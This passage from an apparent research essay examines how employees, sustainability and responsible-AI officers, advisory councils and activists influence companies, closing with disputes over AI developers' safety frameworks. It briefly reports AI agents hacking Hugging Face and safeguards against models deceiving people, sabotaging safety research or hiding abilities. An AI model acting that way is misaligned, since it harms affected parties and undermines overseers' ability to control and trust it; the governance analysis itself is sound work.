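There is no public sign that the companies' safety structures played a part in the petition. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic circulated it and shared it with colleagues at DeepMind before it came out, according to Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The petition does not cite any company's safety framework, and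 the signatories who added comments did so in a personal capacity. Safety teams may have helped indirectly, by hiring people who worry about the risks of AI and letting them discuss those risks at work, but that would leave little public evidence.

The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws have since made a similar demand of the companies themselves. In a September statement, they called on all the frontier laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such a demand is much harder for a company to ignore when its own chief scientist has signed a letter saying that the tools for pacing are needed. The employees' letter may not have prompted the lawmakers, since the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had given them reason enough to act.

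### Do insiders ask for too little?

Employees depend on the company for their pay and often for their friendships, so they have a reason to tone down their demands. Schifeling and Soderstrom cite a 2016 review by Briscoe and Gupta, which found that insiders know more than outsiders about how to change an organisation but mostly limit themselves to persuasion and education. One of the Climate Corps students learned that many people at her manufacturing company didn't believe in man-made climate change. She began talking about "stewardship" and avoiding waste instead, which she found much more effective. This may have been good tactics, but a company that saves energy to cut waste may stop once the savings run out.

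"Pacing the Frontier" shows the same trade-off. Its organisers got many signatures partly by asking for little. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The protesters who marched on AI companies' offices that year wanted a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz would also have gone further than the letter, but he thinks it was about as strong as it could have been without losing signatories.

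Contracts can stop insiders from speaking publicly. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill.

The objection doesn't fit every case. DeepMind's union supporters want to end military uses of Google's AI, which is not a moderate demand. Their bargaining position is unusually strong because the company would find it hard to replace them. Even so, a researcher of Palestinian origin is suing Google, claiming it dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes the claim. Turner and Liguori made their strongest criticisms in public only after they had decided to leave.

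Employees can reduce the risk by acting together across companies. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter calling for limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this would work only if the companies didn't know one another's positions. Both companies later signed deals with the Pentagon.

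## Does a sustainability or responsible-AI executive have the power to concede?

A sustainability or responsible-AI executive can probably concede only small things. A sustainability executive can often agree to a meeting or add a page to a report, but a demand that costs serious money or delays a product usually needs someone else's approval. Research on sustainability executives is only indirect evidence, because it measures companies' social performance and not their responses to activists. A company could pollute less without conceding to anyone, and it could also settle with a campaign group without reducing its pollution.

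Researchers could test the question more directly with existing data. The 2015 study scored companies' receptivity from 1993 to 2009, and another team has since identified the sustainability officers that large US companies appointed between 2002 and 2008. Nobody seems to have combined the two datasets to see whether companies settled more proposals after appointing a sustainability officer.

### Do sustainability officers change anything?

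DuPont appointed the first chief sustainability officer, Linda Fisher, in 2004. Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, from 2005 to 2014. Companies with such an officer did more responsible things, such as investing to cut carbon emissions, and fewer irresponsible ones, such as polluting. The difference was larger for irresponsible activities, at 3.338 units against 1.342 for responsible ones, according to Chen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*.

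The study's explanation is that an officer draws other managers' attention to social issues, and people pay more attention to bad news than to good. A company gets some credit for generous sick leave but far more blame for polluting a river. If that is right, an officer should help activists more when they want a company to stop doing something harmful than when they want it to start something new. The study can't confirm this because it doesn't cover what activists asked for.

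The published summaries differ on what happens when the board also has a sustainability committee. The paper's summary for managers says that both effects became stronger. Chen's article says a committee strengthened the reduction in irresponsible activities but weakened the increase in responsible ones. Chen is probably right, because his version is more detailed and the paper's abstract says only that the results "largely" supported the predictions. He suggests that officers and directors agree on what counts as harm but have different ideas about doing good, and may compete for money and for other executives' support.

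Peters, Romi and Sanchez (2018), in *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance*, followed 419 S&P 500 firms from 2002 to 2008 and found 79 appointments of sustainability officers. They measured performance by a rating agency's count of "concerns", meaning problems with matters such as pollution, employees and product safety. On average, they found no clear change in this count one to four years after an appointment. They concluded that the post may be more symbolic than substantive.

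Results varied with the number of concerns a firm had before the appointment. Firms with no more than one did better than similar firms without a new officer, by 0.68 concerns after three years and 0.92 after four. Firms with two or more, which had the most to fix, showed no improvement. Since a firm with one concern has little room to improve, part of the gap probably arose because the comparison firms got worse, much as the matched firms did in the 2015 study.

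Peters and colleagues expected expertise to matter. About half of the officers had some, under a generous definition that a degree in public policy or experience as a charity director was enough to meet. Badly rated firms that appointed a non-expert had more concerns than similar firms in each of the next three years, while those that appointed an expert did no better than before. This fits the idea that some companies create the post for show.

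But the results for well-rated firms don't fit it. After four years, those that had appointed a non-expert did better than similar firms without a new officer by 1.64 concerns, while those that had appointed an expert did better by only 0.75. Peters and colleagues suggest that a good company's culture shapes an inexperienced officer, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. The sample shrinks by roughly one year's worth of firms at each step, which suggests that the four-year figures rely on appointments made by 2005. There were only 20 such appointments, including nine non-experts, and the 20 were split between well-rated and badly rated firms.

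### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Peters and colleagues looked at what changed after a new appointment, while Fu and colleagues looked at whether a company had an officer, so someone who had been in the job for eight years would count in each of those years. If officers need several years to get anything done, a study that includes long-serving ones should find a larger effect. Some of that effect may also reflect strengths that their companies already had.

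The studies also differed in whom they counted as an officer. Fu and colleagues counted senior executives in the top management team. Peters and colleagues searched for a wider range of titles, including environmental director and environmental health and safety officer. Some people with those titles may have had much less influence than a senior executive.

Even the effect sizes are hard to compare. The average firm in the Peters study had 2.4 concerns, so Chen's reduction of 3.338 units can't mean 3.338 fewer concerns at a typical firm. Chen says the measures were standardised but doesn't explain what a unit represents.

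Neither study can fully separate the officer's effect from the effect of whatever led the company to appoint one. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad*, argue that chief executives consider their competitors' good and bad conduct when deciding whether to create the post. A company whose competitors have just improved is under pressure to improve too, with or without a new executive.

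*Chief Sustainability Officer's Impact on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance Measures* (Jasa, Le and Nie, 2025) found that companies with a chief sustainability officer had better environmental, social and governance ratings, even when compared with similar companies. But raters may be rewarding the appointment itself. Peters and colleagues cite earlier research linking such officers to membership in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, and they infer that the people who run the index take the post into account.

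How much an officer can do may also depend on regulation. Peters and colleagues describe Kanashiro and Rivera's study of toxic emissions at 123 firms, in which officers appeared to make a real difference only where environmental rules were strict. An officer who can warn colleagues about a fine has a stronger argument than one who can only appeal to the company's values. A boycott threat might strengthen an officer's argument in the same way, but these studies didn't test that.

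### What authority consists of

Suppose a campaign group asks a clothing company to publish its suppliers' accident figures and to stop buying from a factory that has had two fires. The sustainability officer may be able to agree to the first demand on her own, because her team writes the report. The second is up to the head of purchasing, who needs 40,000 shirts by August. Whether she can get the company to drop the factory depends on whom she reports to, what budget she controls, whether she can block a decision, how the company pays her and how easily it can dismiss her.

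The executive's reporting line determines who hears the demand next. A Conference Board survey of more than 100 US sustainability executives found that only a third reported directly to the chief executive, according to Employee Benefit News' *Chief sustainability officers struggle to find their footing*. The survey also found that the most effective sustainability teams had longer-serving officers who reported to the chief executive or another top executive. The reporting line may help make these teams effective, but a company that takes sustainability seriously will probably also give the job a better reporting line.

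More sustainability officers now report through the legal department. The share was 21 per cent in *Staying the Course in an Era of Increased Regulation and Political Volatility* (2025), a survey by the US recruitment firm Weinreb Group, up from 10 per cent in 2023. Only 69 officers replied, so 21 per cent is about 14 people, and the true rise could be much smaller or larger.

Having a sustainability officer report to the general counsel could help or hurt activists. Company lawyers handle attempts to exclude shareholder proposals, so an officer in their department may be able to persuade them to settle. But lawyers also worry about liability, and an apology or a promise can be used as evidence in court. The chief sustainability officer of IFF, an ingredients company, told Weinreb that reporting to the general counsel gave her team better access to legal resources, and that she still had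 regular contact with the chief executive and the board.

Money limits what an officer can promise. In the same survey, 57 per cent of respondents named budget or resource constraints as a major challenge, almost as many as named regulation. An officer without a budget can agree to publish a factory's emissions but can't pay to replace its boiler.

Pay may show how much power an officer has. In a draft paper, *Compensation Incentives and the Effect of Chief Sustainability Officers*, Black, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that nearly 39 per cent of S&P 1500 companies had a sustainability executive in 2022. Fewer than 3 per cent of S&P 1500 companies had one among their five highest-paid executives, or about one in 13 of those with the post. Companies with a highly paid officer were less likely to have new social or environmental controversies the following year than those with a lower-paid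 one. They also tended to have fewer controversies to begin with, which the researchers had to adjust for.

Among the highly paid officers, those who received more of their pay as salary did better at improving their companies' sustainability. Black and colleagues reason that an executive whose pay depends on this year's profits has an incentive to avoid projects that pay off later. An officer would likewise have a personal incentive to refuse a concession, such as ending purchases from a factory, if it would reduce her bonus.

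A more senior title doesn't solve the problem by itself. Black and colleagues found that when the chief executive or finance chief was also the sustainability officer, financial performance worsened without any matching improvement in sustainability. A chief executive has the power to concede, so a lack of power can't explain the result. Perhaps a person with two jobs neglects one, or perhaps companies combine the posts to avoid paying for a separate officer.

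There is much less evidence on whether sustainability officers can block decisions and how secure their jobs are. The surveys don't report how many of them can stop a product or a contract. Peters and colleagues mention research on 46 of the world's largest corporations which found that companies had removed these posts as well as created them. An officer who knows her post could be removed may object only when she expects to win.

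### Who can stop the release of an AI model?

AI developers decide separately on each model release, so their rules can give a particular person the right to refuse one. Anthropic has come close to doing this. An earlier version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to keeping the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and let staff report possible breaches to that officer anonymously. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model met the policy's conditions for release. The officer therefore had a share in the decision, which most sustainability officers seem to lack.

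The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, must now approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to existing risks. In those cases, persuading the officer or even the chief executive that a release is safe is not enough.

Anthropic (2026) has also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. The company could therefore agree to a pause if activists demanded one, without breaking its own rules. However, the clarification doesn't name an executive who can make that decision.

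An outsider with a complaint has fewer options than an employee. In early 2026 Anthropic expanded the ways staff can report possible breaches of the policy and let them make informal inquiries first. Its public summary of the changes doesn't mention an equivalent for outsiders. The company has planned to use a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, to identify ways around its models' safeguards. That would suit a researcher who has tricked a model into giving dangerous instructions, but not a campaign group that wants the model withdrawn.

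The rules of three other large developers gave less authority to a single officer. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assessed whether a model's safeguards were good enough and made recommendations. Company leadership made the final decision, and a board committee oversaw it. Under those rules, the head of preparedness could supply the evidence for stopping a release but couldn't stop it alone.

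Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. But Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework left the final decision on deploying its riskiest models to executive officers or their delegates. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied on internal councils to review the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. A council may be harder for a manager to pressure than one person, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who refused them.

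None of these arrangements gives a campaign group a formal part in the decision. They can also change quickly, and the 2025 documents may no longer describe how these companies work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, was the fifth version to take effect between February and July 2026. Activists who spend six months getting to know the person in charge may find that someone else now makes the decision.

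### When does an officer pass demands on, and when does she absorb them?

An officer is useful to activists when she can either grant a demand or take it to someone who must answer it. A fairly junior officer who can add an item to a board committee's agenda may achieve more than a senior one who has informal access to the chief executive but no right to a decision. Chen's finding that officers and committees together did more to reduce harmful conduct is consistent with this, although he attributes it to a shared concern about harm.

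Google's privacy team was responsible for reviewing projects such as the Dragonfly search engine, and its complaints had consequences. There was no similar review process for Alex Turner's proposal to limit military work, which by his account stalled with two policy staff. Neither case involved a chief responsibility officer, but such an officer could easily end up in either position.

A company may appoint someone friendly to deal with activists but leave decisions with the same managers as before. The officer may be sincere, but while she answers letters, attends meetings and explains that change takes time, the head of purchasing never has to meet the people complaining about a factory. The campaign may lose a year, and its supporters may move on to other causes.

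It is also getting harder for outsiders to tell what an officer is doing. About a quarter of the officers in the Weinreb survey said they were communicating less about sustainability in response to political attacks on the subject. Some of them may be getting more done by keeping quiet, but activists can't tell whether a quiet officer is persuading colleagues in private or has stopped trying.

An activist group can find out by asking early who has to approve the demand and when they will decide. An officer who is passing demands on should be able to name a person and a date. If she can't, the group may do better to keep talking to her about disclosure, which she probably controls, and take its larger demands to the chief executive or the board. The protesters who marched through London in February 2026 similarly asked the chief executives of AI companies, not their safety staff, to support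 a pause.

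## Does dialogue with critics win concessions or quiet them?

Companies that collaborate with certain environmental groups face fewer protests and lawsuits from other groups. Researchers have not shown whether this happens because the companies made concessions or because their critics went quiet. Outside advisers to AI companies have had little visible effect on products. The clearest exception is at the police equipment maker Axon, where advisers published their views and later resigned together.

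### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. His example was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the US government created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. To win local support, the agency ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges, which were close to the better-off farmers' organisations.

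The arrangement protected the TVA from local opposition by absorbing potential opponents, but it also gave the colleges and their allies influence over what the agency did. The TVA sided with them against other federal farm agencies and retreated from its plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

Selznick also distinguished sharing real power from sharing only its appearance or paperwork. The colleges had real power, while many of the local farmers' committees mainly helped carry out programmes that others had designed. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for control.

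The 2015 study suggests that activists gradually co-opt the firm, which is the hopeful reading of this account. But the TVA is a weak precedent for that, because the outsiders who changed the agency were already powerful in the region. A campaign group invited to comment on a company's draft report has much less bargaining power.

### The case that dialogue quiets critics

A campaign group's main power over a company is the ability to embarrass it. Once the two have a joint project, an attack on the company also damages the project, in which the group has invested staff and perhaps money. Odziemkowska (2019), in *The Allies Of Others*, reviews research suggesting that a group that collaborates with a company can lose its independence, get distracted from its goals and become less willing to challenge its partner.

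The partner may also protect the company from other groups. One executive expected that if Greenpeace threatened a campaign while the company was working with the animal rights group PETA, PETA would call Greenpeace and vouch for the company. An executive quoted in the same research hoped that "when the rocks get hurled, they'll be hurled at someone else". A representative of the conservation group WWF said Procter & Gamble needed WWF to keep other groups from attacking its pulp purchasing.

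Large companies have specialised units for responding to activists, usually in public affairs, risk management or social responsibility. Balsiger (2014), in *Managing Protest*, sorts companies' responses into six kinds: ignoring a demand, accepting it, compromising, sidestepping it, confronting the activists and preventing protest from starting. Working with a campaign group can be part of several of these responses. A company that works with the group that made a demand may be accepting the demand, but if it finds a friendlier group to work with, it may be sidestepping the demand or trying to isolate the people who made it.

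Mining companies have paid for schools and hospitals near their sites and funded moderate local groups, hoping to marginalise more radical ones. In response to campaigns about what they financed, large banks wrote the Equator Principles, a set of social and environmental guidelines. The guidelines adopted some of the campaigners' demands but covered only project finance and lacked the accountability mechanisms campaigners wanted.

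Prevention relies on information, so staff follow the media and learn which groups are open to a deal. Regular contact with activists also makes protests easier to predict. Nestlé went much further in Switzerland, where it placed someone from a private security company inside a local group that was researching a book about Nestlé. Balsiger draws these examples from case studies, so they show what companies can do but not how often they do it.

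### The case for access

Dialogue also exposes a company to scrutiny. Odziemkowska told the Rotman School of Management that the big risk for firms is opening their doors, documents and processes to organisations that belong to movements critical of big companies. A group that has seen how a factory handles its waste can make a more precise demand than one that hasn't. EDF, the group behind Climate Corps, set up a task force with McDonald's to study how to reduce waste in the company's operations.

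Talks also tend to produce commitments, and Balsiger points out that activists can then hold managers to them. Outside protest can win a promise too, but people who helped write it are more likely to know what it was supposed to mean.

The best evidence for access comes from research on new technology. *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation* (Odziemkowska and Zhu, 2025) compares companies that climate activists had attacked or worked with to companies with similar records of climate innovation that had experienced neither. Attacks led companies to innovate more, mostly in areas close to what they already knew. Collaboration led them to combine knowledge from less familiar areas, as one would expect if the activists had brought ideas the companies lacked.

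Both effects were smaller when the collaboration came after an attack. Odziemkowska and Zhu suggest that companies under fire may want a partner for respectability and be less interested in learning from it. This matters to activists because they usually campaign first and negotiate later. But collaboration that follows a campaign can still succeed. Católica Lisbon's article about the study contrasts Nike's early resistance with the Soy Moratorium, a policy that separated soy buying from deforestation. Greenpeace had campaigned against McDonald's over soy from the Amazon before the two worked together on the policy.

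A company can invent something useful and still refuse what activists asked for, so a new technology isn't a concession. But the study weakens the argument that collaboration is only for show. There is less research on what happens inside joint projects. *Embedded Activism to Develop Climate Solutions* notes that movement organisations run many such projects to bring about reform within companies, but that researchers don't know enough about how they operate.

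### Does one partner reduce protests from other groups?

*Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) examined 136 environmental movement organisations and 600 US firms to see whether a firm that works with one group faces fewer protests, boycotts, lawsuits and other conflicts with the rest of the movement. Conflict fell when the partner was well connected to other groups and motivated to speak well of the company. It also fell when the partner was known for confrontation and for mobilising ordinary supporters. Criticism from others, such as the media, fell as well.

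Partnerships raise the same selection problem as committees, since companies that are already improving may find partners more easily. To address this, Odziemkowska and McDonnell used differences in the two sides' willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to conflict with the company. For example, a campaign group might hire a director who happens to like partnerships. If protests against its new partners then fall, the companies' own improvement is a less likely explanation. This method works only if willingness to collaborate is connected to protest solely through the partnerships.

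Odziemkowska's dissertation includes an earlier study of the same question, covering 110 groups and 179 companies between 2002 and 2012. Companies faced an average of 0.96 challenges in the four years before a collaboration and 0.81 afterwards, a drop of about a sixth. Individual cases varied a great deal. After Coca-Cola began working with Greenpeace, challenges from other environmental groups fell from about four a year to one every two years. The timber company Weyerhaeuser saw no drop after it began working with the Nature Conservancy and Conservation International.

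The earlier study's evidence that the partner's connections matter is weaker than it looks. Odziemkowska treated two groups as connected if they shared a board member. Groups connected to a company's partner were clearly less likely to challenge the company only when the company and the partner were working one to one. In that case, she estimated that a connected group that had challenged the company once would make 0.20 fewer challenges against it the following year.

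The published averages imply that only about 135 of the 131,921 yearly observations recorded such a connection. The correlations also imply that no connected group challenged the company in the year of the connection or the year after. But at the average rate for all pairs of groups and companies, the expected number of challenges in 135 observations is less than one. The expected number for connected groups is somewhat higher because they were more combative than average. The 2024 article covers many more companies and may have a firmer basis for its result.

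The dissertation has better evidence that a combative partner helps. For each extra challenge the partner had made against any company the year before, a firm faced about 0.17 fewer challenges from other groups. Greenpeace, for example, rarely works with companies, so when it does, other activists may conclude that it has learned something good about the company. The partner's standing with politicians, measured by its appearances at congressional hearings, made no clear difference.

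Companies seldom collaborated with the groups that challenged them most. Their most frequent partners were the Environmental Defense Fund and the Nature Conservancy, and neither was among the top ten challengers.

### Fewer protests could mean two things

Suppose six groups are campaigning against a paper company because it buys wood from old forests. The company starts a joint project with one of them, and four of the others stop protesting. They may have stopped because the company changed its suppliers, or because the partner vouched for the company while it kept buying wood from the same forests. A researcher who counts protests would record the same drop either way.

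Odziemkowska tested one version of this question by comparing collaborations meant to improve the company's own environmental performance with outward-looking ones, such as joint education programmes. If activists backed off because they expected the company to improve, a combative partner should have mattered more in the first kind. She found a clear link between having a combative partner and activists backing off only in the second. This suggests that activists were responding to the partner's reputation, although partners in the first kind were less combative on average, so an effect there would have been harder to detect.

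She acknowledges that her study doesn't show how much the collaborations changed the companies' operations or strategy. To find out, a researcher would need a list of each group's earlier demands, the terms of any agreement and an independent record of what the company did next. In the paper company's case, that record could be its timber purchases or satellite images of the forest. If the purchases stopped, the four groups had a good reason to stop pressing the company. If nothing changed and the partner no longer mentioned the forest in public, co-optation would be the better explanation.

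Partnerships that end could provide another test. If protests resume as soon as the partner leaves, even though the company is behaving no worse, the partner's approval had probably been holding protesters back.

Both explanations can be true at once. A company might concede a real improvement in packaging to its partner, for example, and use the partner's goodwill to avoid other groups' demands about forests, which would weaken those groups.

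### Why many collaborations never happen

Activists know that they can lose support by working with a company. In *Frenemies*, Odziemkowska (2022) used 25 years of data on environmental groups and Fortune 500 companies to study why collaborations between them fail to form. She found that collaborations don't form when a group's supporters or fellow activists define themselves by their opposition to companies. A group copes better with such activists if it cooperates rather than competes with them.

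Companies make collaboration harder by looking for partners after a movement has attacked them. They most need to repair their reputation then, but a group that accepts will also look most like a traitor to the movement. In the Academy of Management's *Interview with Responsible Research Paper Award Winner*, Odziemkowska argues that an attack can lead to collaboration only if the wider movement accepts such partnerships and the company's reputation suggests that it will keep its word.

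Activists take a considerable risk when they work with companies. McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes (2021) found in *Bad Company* that after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, groups that had worked with the oil and gas industry lost public support, while groups that had fought it received more in contributions. Odziemkowska put the fall in donations to the collaborators at more than 50 per cent, and it affected groups that had worked with any oil and gas firm, not just BP. Environmental groups then became less willing to collaborate with companies in other industries too.

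These losses complicate the claim that dialogue quiets activists. A group that depends on donations has a strong reason to end a partnership before its supporters leave. The losses also mean that studies of collaboration mostly cover groups whose supporters tolerated it, so the results may not apply to more hostile movements.

### Advisers to technology companies

Unlike these partnerships, the bodies that AI companies set up consist mostly of individuals. An academic on an advisory council usually has no supporters to answer to and no campaign to call off.

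Google announced an external ethics council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year, on subjects such as facial recognition. The council could only give advice, although Google intended to publish a summary of its discussions. Google chose all eight members to represent a range of opinion, without asking anyone whether they accepted these people as representatives. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met, so it changed nothing about the company's products.

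Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, appointed an AI ethics board in 2018. The board's advice was not binding, but it published reports. In 2019 it concluded that facial recognition wasn't reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon said it would not sell the feature for the time being. This was a concession because police forces were potential customers for the feature.

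In 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools. The board objected publicly. Within days, nine members had announced their resignations and Axon had paused the project. Because the resignations and the pause came so close together, amid so much bad press, it is hard to say how much the board's objections contributed to the pause. Axon later set up a new advisory council.

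The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and campaign groups. Its recommendations do not bind its members. The digital rights group Access Now, a member, left in October 2020. It said it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted bans on some uses of facial recognition that the partnership did not support. The partnership carried on, and there is no obvious sign that any company changed course as a result. Other campaign groups stayed, so they may have found membership more useful.

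### The councils set up since 2025

OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI chose the eight members, most of them researchers and clinicians. It said it would remain responsible for its decisions, so the council can't block a product. Before forming the council, the company had consulted several of the members about parental controls, including how to word alerts to parents whose child might be in distress. Their advice was useful, but OpenAI had already decided to build the controls.

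On the day OpenAI announced its council of experts on well-being, chief executive Sam Altman said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Outsiders would want to know what the council thought of that plan, but OpenAI's announcement included no promise to publish the council's advice. The public might learn of a disagreement only from a leak or a resignation.

OpenAI had also appointed a temporary commission in April 2025 to advise on its charitable work. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. The commission published a report in July, and OpenAI soon announced a $50 million fund for non-profits and community organisations. The commission therefore had some visible influence over spending, but its task did not cover model releases.

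Anthropic set up an Economic Advisory Council and a council on national security and the public sector in 2025. It chose the members of both, who advise the company but don't control its decisions. Economists and former officials can improve a company's research or its dealings with government. But they aren't the people protesting outside its office, so appointing them is unlikely to quiet the protests or give the protesters access to the company.

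### What gives an adviser leverage

Axon's advisory board could publish its conclusions, which made them harder to ignore. When it advised against facial recognition, customers and reporters could read its reasons and compare them with what Axon did next. If advice is private, a company can reject it and still mention the adviser's name in public. Members therefore need the right to publish a dissent without the company's approval, and a contract that lets them criticize the company after they leave.

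A threat to resign matters only if the departure would hurt the company. Nine simultaneous resignations made news around the world and left Axon without a functioning board, whereas the Partnership on AI could continue without Access Now. Odziemkowska's results suggest that companies benefit most from the approval of combative partners, so those partners' threats to leave should also be the strongest. But a company that picks its own advisers can avoid appointing anyone whose departure would hurt it. Letting campaign groups choose some of the members would make that harder.

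Advisers also need to hear about a decision before the company announces it. Axon had committed to consulting its board, but the members who resigned said it had bypassed that commitment with its plan for schools. They could then only object in public or leave.

Advisers can resign only once, and a concession they win may not last after they leave. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. Most members of the board that had advised against the technology had resigned more than three years earlier.

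## Can outsiders hold AI developers to their published safety frameworks?

Even without an ally or adviser inside the company, outsiders can quote a published safety framework to show that a developer has missed a deadline or left out a report. But most of the important promises depend on facts only the company has and on words the company interprets. No campaign group appears to have forced a developer to keep one of these promises. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now back some of them, but leave enforcement to public officials.

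### What a framework contains

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI. Anthropic's framework covers, among other dangers, a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon. The safeguards against this danger include filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model.

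Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. This should help outsiders hold the company to its policy, because they know in advance what it is supposed to do.

However, the company runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached the level. Anthropic reports that some of its models clearly approached a threshold, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If the company can't tell whether a model has passed a threshold, an outsider has little chance of proving that a safeguard was due.

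### From a promise to a claim

A campaign group that suspects a developer has skipped a test it promised to run has to quote the promise and document that the company broke it. The group then has to take its case to someone with power over the company, such as a regulator, a large customer or a reporter.

Outsiders can most easily hold a developer to a promise that is specific, has a date and concerns something they can see. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one clause that meets all three conditions: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it went ahead with them. If one came out on 1 March and no other had appeared by mid-September, anyone could show the breach from the dates alone.

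But the clause can't guarantee a good report. Anthropic may remove material for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons, although it must disclose that it has done so.

The same policy has a much vaguer promise about keeping up with competitors. If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce that safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match the rival. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show what evidence Anthropic had, how much better the safeguard was, what it would have cost and how hard the company tried. Anthropic holds most of that information, and the rest is a matter of opinion. Even when the promise applies, the company doesn't have to delay a release.

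Some precise clauses are no use to outsiders either. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, but only employees could find out whether it had. Another clause is very hard to break because it requires Anthropic either to keep to a Risk Report's description of a safeguard or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic could therefore weaken a safeguard and still comply by reporting the change months afterwards, though it is supposed to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

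Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the models were safe, and the policy doesn't commit the company to publishing it.

### Google's missing report

Google launched its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety testing. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics said Google had broken earlier promises. In 2023, Google had told the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models. At a 2024 international summit in Seoul, it also agreed to be open about its safety work, including any part that governments played in testing.

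The gap was easy to document because people could already use the model and Google had published no report on it. Google said that the March version was only experimental and that a model card would follow, and it published one in mid-April. The dispute was therefore over whether an experimental release counts as a release. The promise to the White House could not settle this because it did not define a release or set a deadline.

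On 29 August a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledges. In a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, they said the release set "a dangerous precedent", TIME reported. They also objected that Google had not said whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties.

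Google maintained that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It faced no penalty, since the pledges were voluntary and the letter's signatories were acting as individuals, not on behalf of Parliament. The letter can't have prompted the model card, which had come out four months earlier. The bad press in April may have led Google to publish the card sooner, but the company had already said it would publish one.

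The letter got attention from Fortune, which covered it in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Commenting on the letter, Kidron said that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that the public should know when testing took place and who did it. A pledge to disclose both would have been much harder for Google to dispute.

### An ambiguous rule at OpenAI

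In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework in its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group could appeal to California's SB 53, which took effect that January and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

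OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

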